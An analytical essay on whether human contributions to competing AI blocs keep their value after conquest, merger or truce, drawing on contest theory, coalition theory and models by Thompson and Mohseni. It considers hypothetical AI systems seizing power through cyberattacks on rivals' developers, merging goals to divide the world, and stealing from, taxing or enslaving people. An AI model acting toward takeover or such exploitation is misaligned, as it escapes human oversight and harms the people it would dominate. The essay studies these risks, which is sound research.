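# Which human contributions to rival AI blocs would lose value once the rivalry ends

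## What could people offer to rival AI blocs, and what would it mean for the rivalry to end?

Several AI systems, or groups of them, could reach similar strength and compete for power, although much writing about advanced AI assumes that a single system will pull ahead and decide what happens next. Each competitor might then gain from having people on its side. It is less clear how useful those people would remain once the competition ended. Some of what they contribute may be valuable only while there is a rival to beat, and some may be valuable regardless.

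An AI bloc is a group of AI systems, with or without human owners, that acts together against a rival group. The closest thing to one in 2026 is an AI company with its models, where people still make the major decisions. A future bloc might also be led by human owners. If it won, those owners would be among the winners, and the question of whether people are still useful would apply to everyone else.

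### Six things people can supply

A contribution is something that people can supply to a bloc and could in principle withhold. A book that a developer has already copied into its training data is useful to the developer, but it gives the author little to bargain with because the author cannot take it back.

Labor here means physical work, such as electricians wiring a data center or technicians replacing its failed parts. Legal standing is the legally recognized ability to own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. AI models have no legal standing of their own today. When a developer buys electricity for its models, a company signs the contract and answers in court if the bill goes unpaid.

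Legitimacy is other people's belief that a ruler or system has the right to be obeyed. A tax office may use software to calculate what someone owes, but most people pay because they accept the government's right to tax them. Capital is the money and property that people own. Pension funds now supply it when they buy the bonds of companies that build data centers.

Data means records of what people do and know, including skills that nobody has written down. Some workers wear cameras while they fold clothes or wash dishes so that robots can learn the movements. Oversight means checking what AI systems do, with the power to correct or stop them. For example, a programmer might review AI-written code before it goes live. The categories overlap somewhat, since the worker with the camera supplies labor and data at the same time, but a bloc could easily want one without needing the other.

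How far AI can manage without people in late 2026 depends mostly on whether the work happens on a computer. AI agents complete long software jobs with little help and play a growing part in AI research, but they still need people for most physical work. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing, from mining to working chips, without human labor. Neither has happened. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) adds that chips, power and other hardware take months or years to arrive, however fast the software runs. A bloc that formed today would need people for most of what it did outside its own computers.

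### Conquest, merger or truce

A rivalry ends in conquest when one bloc disables the others or takes them over. The quickest route that *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* considers is a cyberattack on the rival's developers. The attacker could delete the rival's models or plant small, hard-to-trace faults that spoil their training. Winning political office or buying up all the computing power would probably take too long against a competitor only months behind.

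A leader can pull away only if the time it needs to double its capability is much shorter than its lead over its nearest rival. Otherwise, the rival catches up before the lead has grown. Training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, so a close race allows few rounds of improvement, which is one reason the essay leans weakly against a runaway. A contest that ended in days would leave almost no time for anyone to recruit people as partners.

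The second way the rivalry could end is through a merger, in which the blocs become one. Companies merge by pooling ownership, but AI systems might merge more closely by building a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals and handing their resources over to it. This is speculative and assumes that each system can isolate its own goals and verify that the successor has them, which may be hard if those goals lie somewhere inside a neural network. A looser deal could also end the rivalry, and the AI 2027 scenario includes one in which the leading American and Chinese systems join forces and split the world.

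In a lasting truce, the rivals survive, each able to defend itself, and stop trying to defeat one another. There might be a handful of them, balanced like great powers, or a vast population trading in a market. Writers on the subject call such a world multipolar. They call a world unipolar when a single superintelligence defeats all the others, as *The Polarity Problem* describes.

The victor is the AI coalition that remains once no rival can threaten it. Conquest and merger both produce a victor, but a truce does not, because the old rival still exists and could become an enemy again. Human help against that rival may therefore keep some of its value. A pause in which both sides rearm is part of the rivalry.

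### The hope, and the doubt about it

Mohseni collects several versions of the hope that AIs which need people will treat them well. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that well-paid jobs may survive even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. But he allows that if energy can be turned into computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson holds that people who remain indispensable "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making".

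Rivalry seems to strengthen the hope, because it gives people a second buyer for what they offer. If one AI robs people, they may be able to move to another's territory, a possibility that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models formally. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes the political argument that many AIs might be the lesser evil, because rule by a single unchecked power has historically gone together with totalitarianism. Some people have gone further and proposed setting AIs to watch and betray one another for humanity's benefit.

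A bloc that recruits people in order to win has a reason to keep them until it wins, but perhaps not afterwards. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models an authoritarian regime in which three agents share the spoils of office according to their power. Two of them may combine to remove the third even though both foresee that they will then turn on each other. If partners of comparable standing can ally on those terms, a bloc's eagerness to recruit people during a contest is weak evidence that it will want them once the contest is over.

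Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the lead author of AI 2027, used colonial history to illustrate this doubt in an online comment. The European powers fought one another constantly, he observed, but still divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagined an adviser in a Native American nation who reasons that the laws that keep the peace among Europeans will also protect the nation if it registers as a state, signs treaties and relies on the balance of power. The adviser would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expected much the same if there were several powerful AIs, which might compete furiously, or even fight, and still leave people out of any settlement they reached.

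The adviser is a caricature of a real position. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people facing vastly more capable robots would be like retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell. They want neighbors who respect property, and they are reasonably safe if those neighbors rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Hanson's argument depends mostly on that condition, because AIs that could merge their goals might have no use for law among themselves, and then nothing would oblige them to preserve it for anyone else.

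Kokotajlo expected the pattern in his comparison to continue, but he had no study to support it. He also guessed that wars between AIs might consist mainly of maneuver, propaganda and hacking, with the losing side surrendering early. He said he was only "spitballing" about this, and he was much less confident in it than in the first pattern.

The comment also simplifies the history. European powers fought over colonies as well as dividing them, and native nations took sides in those wars, with results that varied considerably among nations. The comparison still shows, more narrowly, that rivalry among strong powers does not by itself protect a weaker party between them.

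### Riker's size principle

Political science has a more exact version of the doubt. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the American political scientist William Riker proposed that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger" (quoted in Damiani, 2026, *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*). When the prize is fixed and taken from the losers, each member beyond the number needed to win takes a share of it and leaves one fewer loser to take it from. A coalition larger than it needs to be therefore gains by shedding members. Riker's historical example was Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829 as the head of a party that nearly everybody claimed to belong to, and who set about driving some of them out.

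Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory* works through a five-player game from the later debate. A coalition of all five wins nothing, because there is no one left to win from. Four players together win 20 from the fifth, or 5 each. Three win 30 from the other two, or 10 each. Any three members of a coalition of four can therefore double their winnings by expelling the fourth, who goes from winning 5 to losing 15.

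The principle's assumptions could each fail between people and AIs. One is that the game is zero-sum, so that whatever one player gains, others lose. If a member adds to the total, expelling that member loses what they add. A bloc that has just won with the help of human electricians still has a power grid to run, so a larger share of the spoils is no reason to dismiss them. Riker's result fully applies only to a partner who contributes nothing beyond helping the bloc win.

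It also assumes good information. Riker imagined 101 players, with two loyal groups of 48 and five independents, so each group needs three of the five to reach a majority of 51. A leader who cannot be sure that offers will hold does better to approach four or five. Damiani finds this part of the reasoning loose, but it is plausible that uncertainty makes coalitions larger than they need to be. People might then gain a place in a bloc as insurance and lose it once the outcome was no longer in doubt.

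Finally, the principle allows side payments, in which members compensate one another. Robert Butterworth, another political scientist, used such payments in 1971 to reverse the result. In the five-player game, the fourth member can offer 6 to each of the other three for permission to stay. Each of the three then gets 11 instead of the 10 they would get by expelling him, and he loses 13 instead of 15. Riker answered that this amounts to a three-player coalition worth 33, when the rules make it worth 30.

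Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith later gave a better reason why the bargain would not hold, as Damiani recounts. A coalition is stable only if every group inside it receives at least what that group could win alone. The paying member and any two of the others have a total of 9, but could win 30 by leaving together. On this basis, McKelvey and Smith proved the size principle for a class of symmetric games, though Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, judged the principle valid only for a very restricted class. Butterworth's example is still useful because it shows that someone with a great deal to lose from exclusion may manage to stay in the coalition and still do badly.

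Riker applied the idea to war and concluded that coalitions that win total wars soon break up. The historical record partly supports him. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* counts 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later went to war with each other. In *Victims of Success*, Davis examined the victorious great-power coalitions from the defeat of Napoleon to 1945. The usual explanation is that allies quarrel over spoils and come to fear one another, but he found that only the collapse of the Second World War alliance fitted it, and only in part. Political and ideological differences more often explained the quarrels. The states in these studies still had armies when their wars ended, but people might have very little with which to resist being dropped by a much stronger AI that no longer needed their help.

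### Usefulness, promises and care

Whether a victor would still gain from a human contribution does not determine whether it would honor the terms on which it got that contribution. A bloc might promise people a share of the future in return for help now. But a side that expects to grow stronger cannot convincingly assure the other that it will keep the bargain once it could demand a better one, a problem Mohseni takes from the theory of conflict. A victor could cheat a partner who was still useful or, if it had found some way to bind itself, keep its promise to one who no longer was.

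According to Mohseni's summary, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Such an AI would look after people regardless of the value of their labor or legal standing, even if they had nothing to offer it.

Without care or a binding promise from the AIs, usefulness is one of the few things people would have to bargain with. It does not guarantee a good bargain. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what that side would have if the talks failed, and a stronger party can make that outcome very bad for the weaker one. Mohseni stresses that a peaceful agreement both sides accept can still leave people worse off than if they had never met the AI. But losing their usefulness would not necessarily lead to people being harmed. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites for the opposing view,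 argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to hurt them.

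## How can a contribution that only helps to win be told from one that is useful anyway?

Most human contributions would do more than help a bloc win, so their value has two parts. Contest value is what a contribution adds to a bloc's chance of winning, and it is zero when no rival remains. Lasting value is what a contribution adds to the bloc's output or security whether or not a rival exists.

### An even contest

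Economists who study conflict have a standard tool for the first part. A contest success function turns the strength of each side into its chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare it to the formula that relates a factory's inputs to its output, except that the result is a probability and each side's input lowers the other side's result. The most common version goes back to Gordon Tullock, an economist who used it to study lobbying. A bloc of strength a facing a bloc of strength b wins with probability

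a / (a + b).

Strength covers everything that counts toward winning, such as chips, software, money and human help. The value of a contribution to a bloc is then

(chance of winning with it − chance without it) × prize + output,

where output is whatever the contribution produces regardless of the contest.

Suppose two blocs each have a strength of 50 and are competing for a prize worth 1,000. A group of people would add 10 to the strength of whichever bloc they joined and 5 to its output. Each bloc has an even chance of winning if the group stays neutral, but a bloc the group joins has a chance of 60/110, or about 54.5%. The group is therefore worth about 45.5 to that bloc for improving its chance of winning, plus 5 for the added output.

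They are worth more if they would otherwise join the rival. The bloc's chance of winning the prize would then fall to 50/110, or about 45.5%, so having them on its side instead of the rival's is worth 90.9 + 5. Once the rival has gone, the bloc is certain to win the prize with or without them, so they are worth only the 5.

These figures are invented, and others would give very different results. For example, a group that added only 1 to strength but 50 to output would be worth about 55 to a bloc during the contest and 50 after it.

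The prize here is the difference between winning and losing, so it shrinks if losing is tolerable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing to build superintelligence. The winner's advantage in the model ranges from 0, where winning first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. With an advantage of 0.7, the 45.5 in the example would fall to about 32. Blocs that expect defeat to be fatal have the most reason to recruit people.

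*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes competing AI labs in much the same way. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab has some chance of winning a commercial prize and keeps a base value even if a rival wins it. Three evenly matched labs each have a one-in-three chance. On the paper's illustrative numbers, help that let one lab finish a month sooner would raise its chance to about 35%, but the same help given to all three labs would leave their chances unchanged. A contribution can therefore lose its contest value before the rivalry ends, because every bloc has it.

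### When one bloc is far ahead

If the blocs instead have strengths of 90 and 10, people who join the leader raise its chance of winning from 90% to 90.9%, which is worth about 9. Joining the laggard raises its chance from 10% to 18.2%, which is worth about 82. The leader gains little from more help because it will probably win anyway, so contest value can fade for the likely winner well before victory.

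That holds only if people who don't join the leader stay neutral. If they would otherwise join the laggard, they are still worth 90.9 to the leader, the same as in the even contest. About 9 of this comes from the leader's own gain and 82 from stopping the laggard from catching up. People facing a bloc that is likely to win would therefore do much better if they could plausibly join the other side. They don't have that option if the laggard cannot reach them or cannot protect them once they join.

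Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found a related tendency among three players competing for a single prize. When two of them ally, they tend to be the two weaker players joining against the strongest. But they ally only if the contest has increasing returns, meaning roughly that their combined strength wins more than their separate strengths would.

Tullock's formula is also only one choice. It has a more general form that raises each strength to a power m before comparing them. When m is high, a modest lead makes victory almost certain, and when m is near zero the contest is close to a lottery. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative based on the difference between the two strengths instead of their ratio:

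1 / (1 + exp[k(b − a)]),

where k sets how much a given difference counts. In this version, a small addition to strength changes the chances of leader and laggard by the same amount. The table applies all three versions to the same group of people, leaving out the 5 they add to output and using a value of k from Hirshleifer's own examples.

| Contest formula | Joining a level bloc, 50 v 50 | Joining the leader, 90 v 10 | Joining the laggard, 90 v 10 | Joining one bloc instead of its rival, 50 v 50 | Joining one bloc instead of its rival, 90 v 10 |
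|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, m = 1 | 45.5 | 9.1 | 81.8 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Ratio, m = 3 | 133.4 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 266.9 | 9.9 |
| Difference, k = 0.04 | 98.7 | 12.6 | 18.2 | 197.4 | 30.7 |

Help is worth less to a clear leader in every row. But the value of keeping people away from the rival persists only in the first row, so the option of changing sides may be worth much less than the simple formula implies. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited open battlefields with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Nobody knows which would better describe a struggle between AI blocs. Gan uses the difference form, with arrival dates in place of strengths.

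The choice of form also affects whether a rivalry can end by surrender. Under the difference form, one side may find it best to commit nothing, which never happens under the ratio form. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 to the contest, and the second commits nothing but keeps a 6.7% chance of the prize. A bloc that gave up like this would stop bidding for human help even though it still existed.

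### Votes and thresholds

Some contests, such as votes, depend on reaching a threshold. Suppose that two large blocs hold 45 votes each, people hold 10, and a decision needs a simple majority. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to measure each player's power by looking at every possible order in which the players could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the player whose arrival first creates a majority is pivotal. In a vote, a player's Shapley value is the share of orders in which that player is pivotal.

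No player here has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the second to join always creates the majority. Each player joins second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. People have less than a quarter as many votes as either large bloc but the same power, and they would have just as much if the split were 49, 49 and 2.

If the two large blocs merge, the new bloc has 90 votes and can win every vote alone. The people's Shapley value falls to zero, although they still have their 10 votes. The same happens without a merger if the votes are split 51, 39 and 10, because the largest bloc then has a majority by itself.

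Conquest usually has the same effect. If one large bloc disappears along with its votes, the survivor has 45 of the remaining 55, a majority by itself. But if the rules still require 51 votes, a majority of the original 100, the survivor cannot act without the people, and the survivor and the people each have a Shapley value of one half. Removing the rival has then made the people more powerful, because the support the survivor needs no longer depends on the rival's size. Physical work can be like this too, since a power plant needs a certain amount of repair however many enemies its owner has.

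### Three ways to lose value

People could become worth less to a bloc for three reasons, one of which is that the contest may end and their contest value would be lost. In the first example, that removes 45.5 and leaves 5.

The bidding effect, which raises people's pay because another bloc would pay for the same contribution, may also end. Suppose that people produce 5 for either bloc, add nothing to its strength, and could make 1 on their own. Two blocs competing for them would bid up to 5. A single remaining bloc could offer barely more than 1, because they would have no better offer. Their work would be just as useful as before, but they would be paid much less for it. Bargaining models help to separate this loss from a real fall in demand by varying how well AI can manage without people.

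Human contributions lose value through replacement when AI or robots can do the same thing more cheaply. If a robot can make the same contribution, worth 5, at a cost of 3, no bloc would pay people more than 3 for it, however many blocs there are. This loss doesn't depend on whether the rivalry ends.

When people lose their jobs after their bloc wins, the cause may be AI replacing them rather than the end of the rivalry. The two are easy to confuse because the same improvement in AI may let the bloc both defeat its rival and do without people. To separate them, one can imagine the same victory without the new technology, then the same technology with the rival still standing, and consider whether people would lose their jobs in each case.

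Politics has a version of this problem. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, describes leaders who accept anyone's support while they are trying to gain power and later replace the supporters they like or trust least. Of the 21 ministers Fidel Castro appointed after his victory in 1959, two had gone by the end of that year, and he replaced four more in 1960. In the model, the leader needs as many supporters after taking power as before, and loyal support is as useful as ever. The leader dismisses some supporters because he has found others to replace them.

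Keeping two blocs in balance could preserve contest value and the bidding effect, but it would not help people whose work a robot could do better and more cheaply. It might even speed up their replacement if each bloc feared losing its workers to the other.

### Questions to ask about each contribution

It helps most to ask who the audience or opponent is. A person who persuades neutral governments not to sell chips to a rival is working against that rival, so the work ends when the rival falls. Repairing a transformer is still useful afterward because it isn't directed at the rival. One way to check is to describe the job without mentioning the rival and see whether any work remains.

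Wallander's *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000) uses a similar distinction to explain why NATO outlived the Soviet threat it was created to meet. Some assets suit only one purpose or opponent, while others can serve new ones. American naval bases in the western Pacific were useful after the Cold War only if a new security problem arose there, but aircraft carriers could go elsewhere. Wallander expected NATO to drop what it had built specifically against the Soviet Union and to put its general procedures to new uses.

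A contribution's value also depends on whether a bloc can store or copy it. Once a bloc has recorded how a skilled worker does a job, the recording may stay useful for years, but the worker has nothing more to sell unless the job changes. Repairs can't be stored this way because next year's faults haven't happened yet. Copying can also remove contest value early. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its findings on how to build more capable AI. No lab can then get ahead by moving faster, so there is no longer a contest to win.

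The most a bloc will pay for human work is the price of a substitute plus whatever it is worth to the bloc not to wait for one. In Gan's calibration, each month of delay lowers a lab's odds against a given rival by about 7%, and a two-year delay cuts them to a sixth. If robots will be ready in two years and people are ready now, a bloc in a close race may pay people far more than the robots would cost. Once the bloc has won, it can wait without risking defeat, so the extra it paid to avoid the delay was contest value, even though the work itself is still needed.

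The last question is whether the contribution guards against dangers inside the coalition. A winning coalition has no outside rival, but its members may still distrust one another, or its systems may fail. NATO had this kind of function from the start. Lord Ismay, its first secretary general, famously said its purpose was to keep "the Russians out, the Americans in, and the Germans down", and only the first of these aims concerned the enemy. Wallander argued that NATO lasted partly because it had already developed ways for its members to negotiate with and reassure each other, though the study was a preliminary test on a single alliance.

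A small change to the contest function can represent such dangers. Jia and colleagues describe a version, a / (s + a + b), in which the extra term s allows for the possibility that nobody wins. It could also stand for the risk that a victorious coalition breaks down, for example because its members later split. With a strength of 100, no rival and an s of 10, a victor would have a 91% chance of keeping the prize. People who added 10 to its strength would raise that chance to nearly 92%, which is worth about 7.6 when the prize is 1,000. Their contribution would still have value after the rivalry ended, even though it works by making the coalition stronger.

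### Where the formula can mislead

The worked example treats the prize as fixed, but people may be part of what makes it valuable. Hirshleifer noted that a fuller model would let the prize's value depend on how the contestants used their resources. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* compares models in which groups produce things as well as fight over them with models in which groups only compete for a fixed sum. A new member enlarges the total in the first kind but is one more claimant in the second.

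Suppose the prize is an economy worth 1,000 with people working in it and 800 without them. A victor that did without people would lose 200, even if their help during the contest was judged to have a lasting value of only 5. These people could include some who never joined either bloc.

Strengths may not simply add up, either. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) models alliances whose members' efforts make each other more effective. With a middling value for this effect, people with a strength of 10 who joined a bloc with a strength of 50 would raise it to about 105 instead of 60. Their joining would then be worth 177 in winning chances instead of 45.5. At the extreme, the departure of any one member reduces the alliance's strength to zero.

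Human maintenance of data centers may be close to that extreme in 2026, because computers that nobody repairs eventually stop working. They would also stop working after a victory, so a very high contest value is not evidence that lasting value is low.

When two causes reinforce each other, there may be no single answer to how much each contributes. Gan examines two reasons why racing labs run a much higher risk of catastrophe than labs that agree on a common pace: the labs are competing for a prize, and each counts only part of the danger it creates. Removing the competition first closes 91% of the gap in risk, but removing it after the other cause closes only 39%. Gan also reports the average of the two, 65%, which is the Shapley value.

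People's contributions could lose value both when the rivalry ends and when AI replaces them, and how much each event removes depends on which comes first. If AI learned to do people's work before either bloc won, victory would remove little value because their contributions would already be worth little. If victory came first, it would remove the value their contributions had only for winning, and later replacement would remove the rest.

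## Does competition between AIs create the demand for people, or only raise their price?

The bidding effect raises what people are paid while AI blocs compete for them. It doesn't show that the rivalry creates the demand for them, because a second bidder makes no difference if people have nothing an AI wants.

Two recent models lead to opposite conclusions about people's prospects, but in both, rivalry between AIs improves the terms people get and doesn't create the demand for them. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson argues that even an AI indifferent to human welfare would usually stop short of taking everything people have. Mohseni argues that people can't rely on being useful, because AI will come to need them less.

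### Thompson's four cases

Thompson imagines an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. People own the zinc. The AI can buy it or steal it, and stealing is cheaper. He then takes away people's protections one at a time.

At first, governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. The threat deters theft only if people would carry it out, which they will do if punishing the AI harms them less than putting up with the theft. In that case, the AI buys the zinc. Otherwise, it steals the zinc and nobody responds.

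In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighboring areas, and people can move some of their zinc production there. The AI can steal everything once, after which people leave for good, or it can skim a smaller amount every year so that they stay. Let S be what it gets in the year it steals everything, s what it gets in each year after that, and T what it gets each year from skimming. Its patience, δ, is the value it puts today on one unit of zinc a year from now, and lies between 0 and 1. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1− δ). The AI therefore skims if

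δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The AI holds back if what it would lose later by stealing outweighs the extra it could take now. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least two thirds. An AI that valued next year's zinc at less than two thirds of this year's would take everything.

In this case the AI never pays for zinc, because skimming it is always better for the AI than buying it. Fleeing helps people only because the neighboring AI takes less from them, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. Thompson assumes this lower rate and does not derive it from competition.

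In the third case there is a single dominant AI, or several that collude, and people have nowhere to go. The AI can tax them or steal everything. If it steals everything, people have little reason to produce much in later years, so its income falls as it did when they fled. The same inequality determines whether the AI taxes rather than steals, so with the same numbers δ must again be at least two thirds.

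In this model, the AI therefore still has a reason for restraint after a rivalry ends. But people are worse off if restraint fails, because they can no longer flee and so lose more in later years. Rivals may also make restraint a little more likely. If people who fled took all their production with them, s would be zero and the AI would need a patience of only 0.6.

Thompson takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson asked why people in part of 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to roving bandits who robbed them and left. The warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, took a share of whatever his subjects produced, so he gained from protecting them against other thieves. Olson called this kind of stake an encompassing interest. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in his subjects' income will spend money on public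 order until the last dollar he spends raises their income by only three dollars.

Olson's ruler sets the tax out of the same self-interest, raising it until a further increase would shrink production so much that he collected less. His subjects are better off than under anarchy, but he leaves them only as much as benefits him. If they could move away, he would have to leave them enough to make staying worthwhile. Thompson accepts that an AI monopolist might enslave people outright even if it had a use for them. It would then feed and educate them as far as this raised their output.

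In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to deal with people, so it has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if

β ≥ I / E,

where E is the value of the zinc it would buy, I is what it would gain by ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere, and β is its patience over the wait for delivery. If E is 50 and I is 40, β must be at least 0.8.

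*Trading With Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) describes producers in west central Africa, shortly before colonial rule, who dealt with middlemen strong enough to rob them. The producers used credit to make trade more profitable than plunder and charged traveling traders tribute to cover the risk. But this worked only because the middlemen wanted what the producers made.

### How an undecided contest affects patience

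Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make powerful ones more likely to plunder. But an AI's patience also depends on whether it expects to keep what it controls. Olson noted that a ruler who may lose a territory in war has less reason to care about that territory's future, even if he is confident he will still rule somewhere.

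In the example above, suppose the AI has a patience of 0.95 but faces a 30% chance each year of losing its people to a rival. Next year's zinc is then worth only 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 to it, just under two thirds, so it takes everything now. A victor with the same patience and no such risk would tax people instead. The end of the rivalry would then make people safer from plunder, even if it also left them with worse terms.

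Evidence from eastern Congo supports Olson's reasoning. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025) studies rebels who lost the ability to tax villages they had controlled. An earlier version, *On the Ends of the State* (2021), draws on records from 239 villages. Before 2009, an armed group of Rwandan origin governed most of one chiefdom, where it ran courts, collected taxes and rarely attacked the villages. It took about $500 a year from each village in poll taxes and about $83 by pillage. Then 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove it into a nearby forest. It could still raid the villages but no longer tax them, and its pillaging rose by 350% there but did not change elsewhere.

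A former member of an armed group told the researchers, "Those who prefer to pillage, it is because they know they cannot stay." The researchers ruled out other explanations, including retaliation and fighting with the army. But the operation was a more drastic change than an uncertain war, because it ended the group's taxation altogether.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that settled rulers are so much better than roving ones. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objected that Olson's theory assumes a ruler maximizes profit like a business, but Stalin and Mao did not. An AI that maximized paperclips would fit that assumption better than they did. But an AI that won the rivalry might care more about its own security than about output, and it could then accept lower output in exchange for a smaller or poorer human population.

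### Mohseni's bargaining model

Mohseni sets a higher standard than Thompson. He asks whether people would be better off than they were before AI, not just whether they would avoid losing everything.

In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce with no human contribution, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The sustaining share is the fraction of resources that people need to keep up the labor, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. If people get less, the AI's productivity falls to θ times its full level.

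The pre-AI baseline is how well off people were when they had all the resources but no AI. If bargaining failed, they might lose a fight with the AI or lose land and energy to it, so their disagreement point can be below the baseline.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. With the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, people who receive a share x of resources get a payoff of

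1 − e^(−10x).

The baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63, and people now need only 10% of resources to reach it. Suppose also that the sustaining share is 5%, and that people would lose half their baseline if bargaining failed, which puts their disagreement point at about 0.32.

Mohseni's Theorem 1 gives the limit on what exchange can do for people when the AI doesn't care about them. A division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

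θ < 1 − (the larger of the sustaining share and the share people need to reach the baseline).

In the example, the AI gains from a deal only if θ is below 0.9. People's cooperation adds a fraction 1 − θ of the AI's full output, so the deal must take less than that. The AI's overall capability doesn't affect the limit, because a more capable AI produces more both with and without people.

The theorem also covers threats. If people could damage the AI when bargaining failed, it would give up somewhat more to avoid the damage. At θ = 1, people with nothing else to offer would reach their baseline only if they could destroy more than 10% of the AI's output. Mohseni does not count such an arrangement as mutually beneficial, because the AI would do better without people.

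Even if a good division exists, people may not get it. In Proposition 2, an AI that has nearly all the bargaining power but still prefers paying people to working alone leaves them with either the sustaining share or their disagreement point, whichever gives them more. In the example, the 5% sustaining share gives them about 0.39, well below the baseline, no matter how much the AI depends on them.

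Competition changes this result. In Remark 9, two or more AIs bid for people who can work with only one of them. Each AI is willing to bid up to a share of 1 − θ, where winning is no better than losing, so people get the whole value of their cooperation. The table compares the two situations, with people's share of resources in brackets.

| Independence, θ | Several AIs bidding | One AI with nearly all the bargaining power |
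|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 (50%) | 0.39 (5%) |
| 0.8 | 0.86 (20%) | 0.39 (5%) |
| 0.9 | 0.63 (10%) | 0.39 (5%) |
| 0.95 | 0.39 (5%) | 0.39 (5%) |
| 1 | 0.32 (no deal) | 0.32 (no deal) |

The difference between the two columns is the effect of bidding. At θ = 0.5, people lose most of their payoff if the rivalry ends, even though the surviving AI needs their work as much as before. At θ = 0.95, competition no longer raises their payoff, because the most any AI would bid is what a lone AI would have to pay to keep people working. Above θ = 0.95, no AI bids, however many there are.

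People would lose less if they could bargain well with the surviving AI. If a lone AI at θ = 0.5 had the same bargaining power as people, people in the model would get about 18% of resources and a payoff of 0.84, well above their baseline. Bargaining power also mattered a lot when Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions. The condition in Theorem 1 held in 62% of them, but people ended up above their baseline without any care from the AI in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

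Having several AIs doesn't guarantee several bidders. Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Two blocs could also stop bidding against each other without merging if they agreed on what to pay.

People also compete with one another. In Proposition 8, an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups. The groups can undercut one another until the chosen group gets no more than its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. That payoff is 0.32 in the example, even if the AI depends heavily on the work. The result is a bargaining counterpart to the economist Pascual Restrepo's finding that wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work.

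Remark 9 covers a market with many buyers and one seller, and Proposition 8 covers one with one buyer and many sellers. A real market for human help would probably have many of both, and the price would depend on which side was scarcer. Two blocs bidding for millions of interchangeable workers might not raise pay much. A union or government that controlled the whole supply could charge much more, because nobody could undercut it.

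The benefits may also go to a small group. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. This group stays above its baseline until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. The rest would need the AI to care about them a great deal to stay above their baseline, even when θ is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

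### The assumption that divides them

Thompson assumes that human output stays worth taking. In his examples of rivalry and monopoly, an AI that steals everything always gets less in later years (s) than one that skims or taxes (T). This is reasonable if only people can run the mines. But if the AI could seize the mines and run them with robots, it might lose little by driving people away.

Under his own inequality, the result would change quickly as s rises. With S at 100 and T at 40, raising s from 10 to 30 raises the patience the AI needs from 0.67 to 0.86, and at s = 35 it needs 0.92. At s = 40, the AI would have to value next year's zinc as much as this year's, which the model rules out, so no AI would hold back. Payment in advance also fails if an AI can do as well by ignoring people as by buying from them, because I is then at least as large as E and even a very patient AI has no reason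 to pay.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. Under his inequality, though, it seems that even a patient AI could take everything if people could neither credibly punish it nor leave, and it no longer needed their output.

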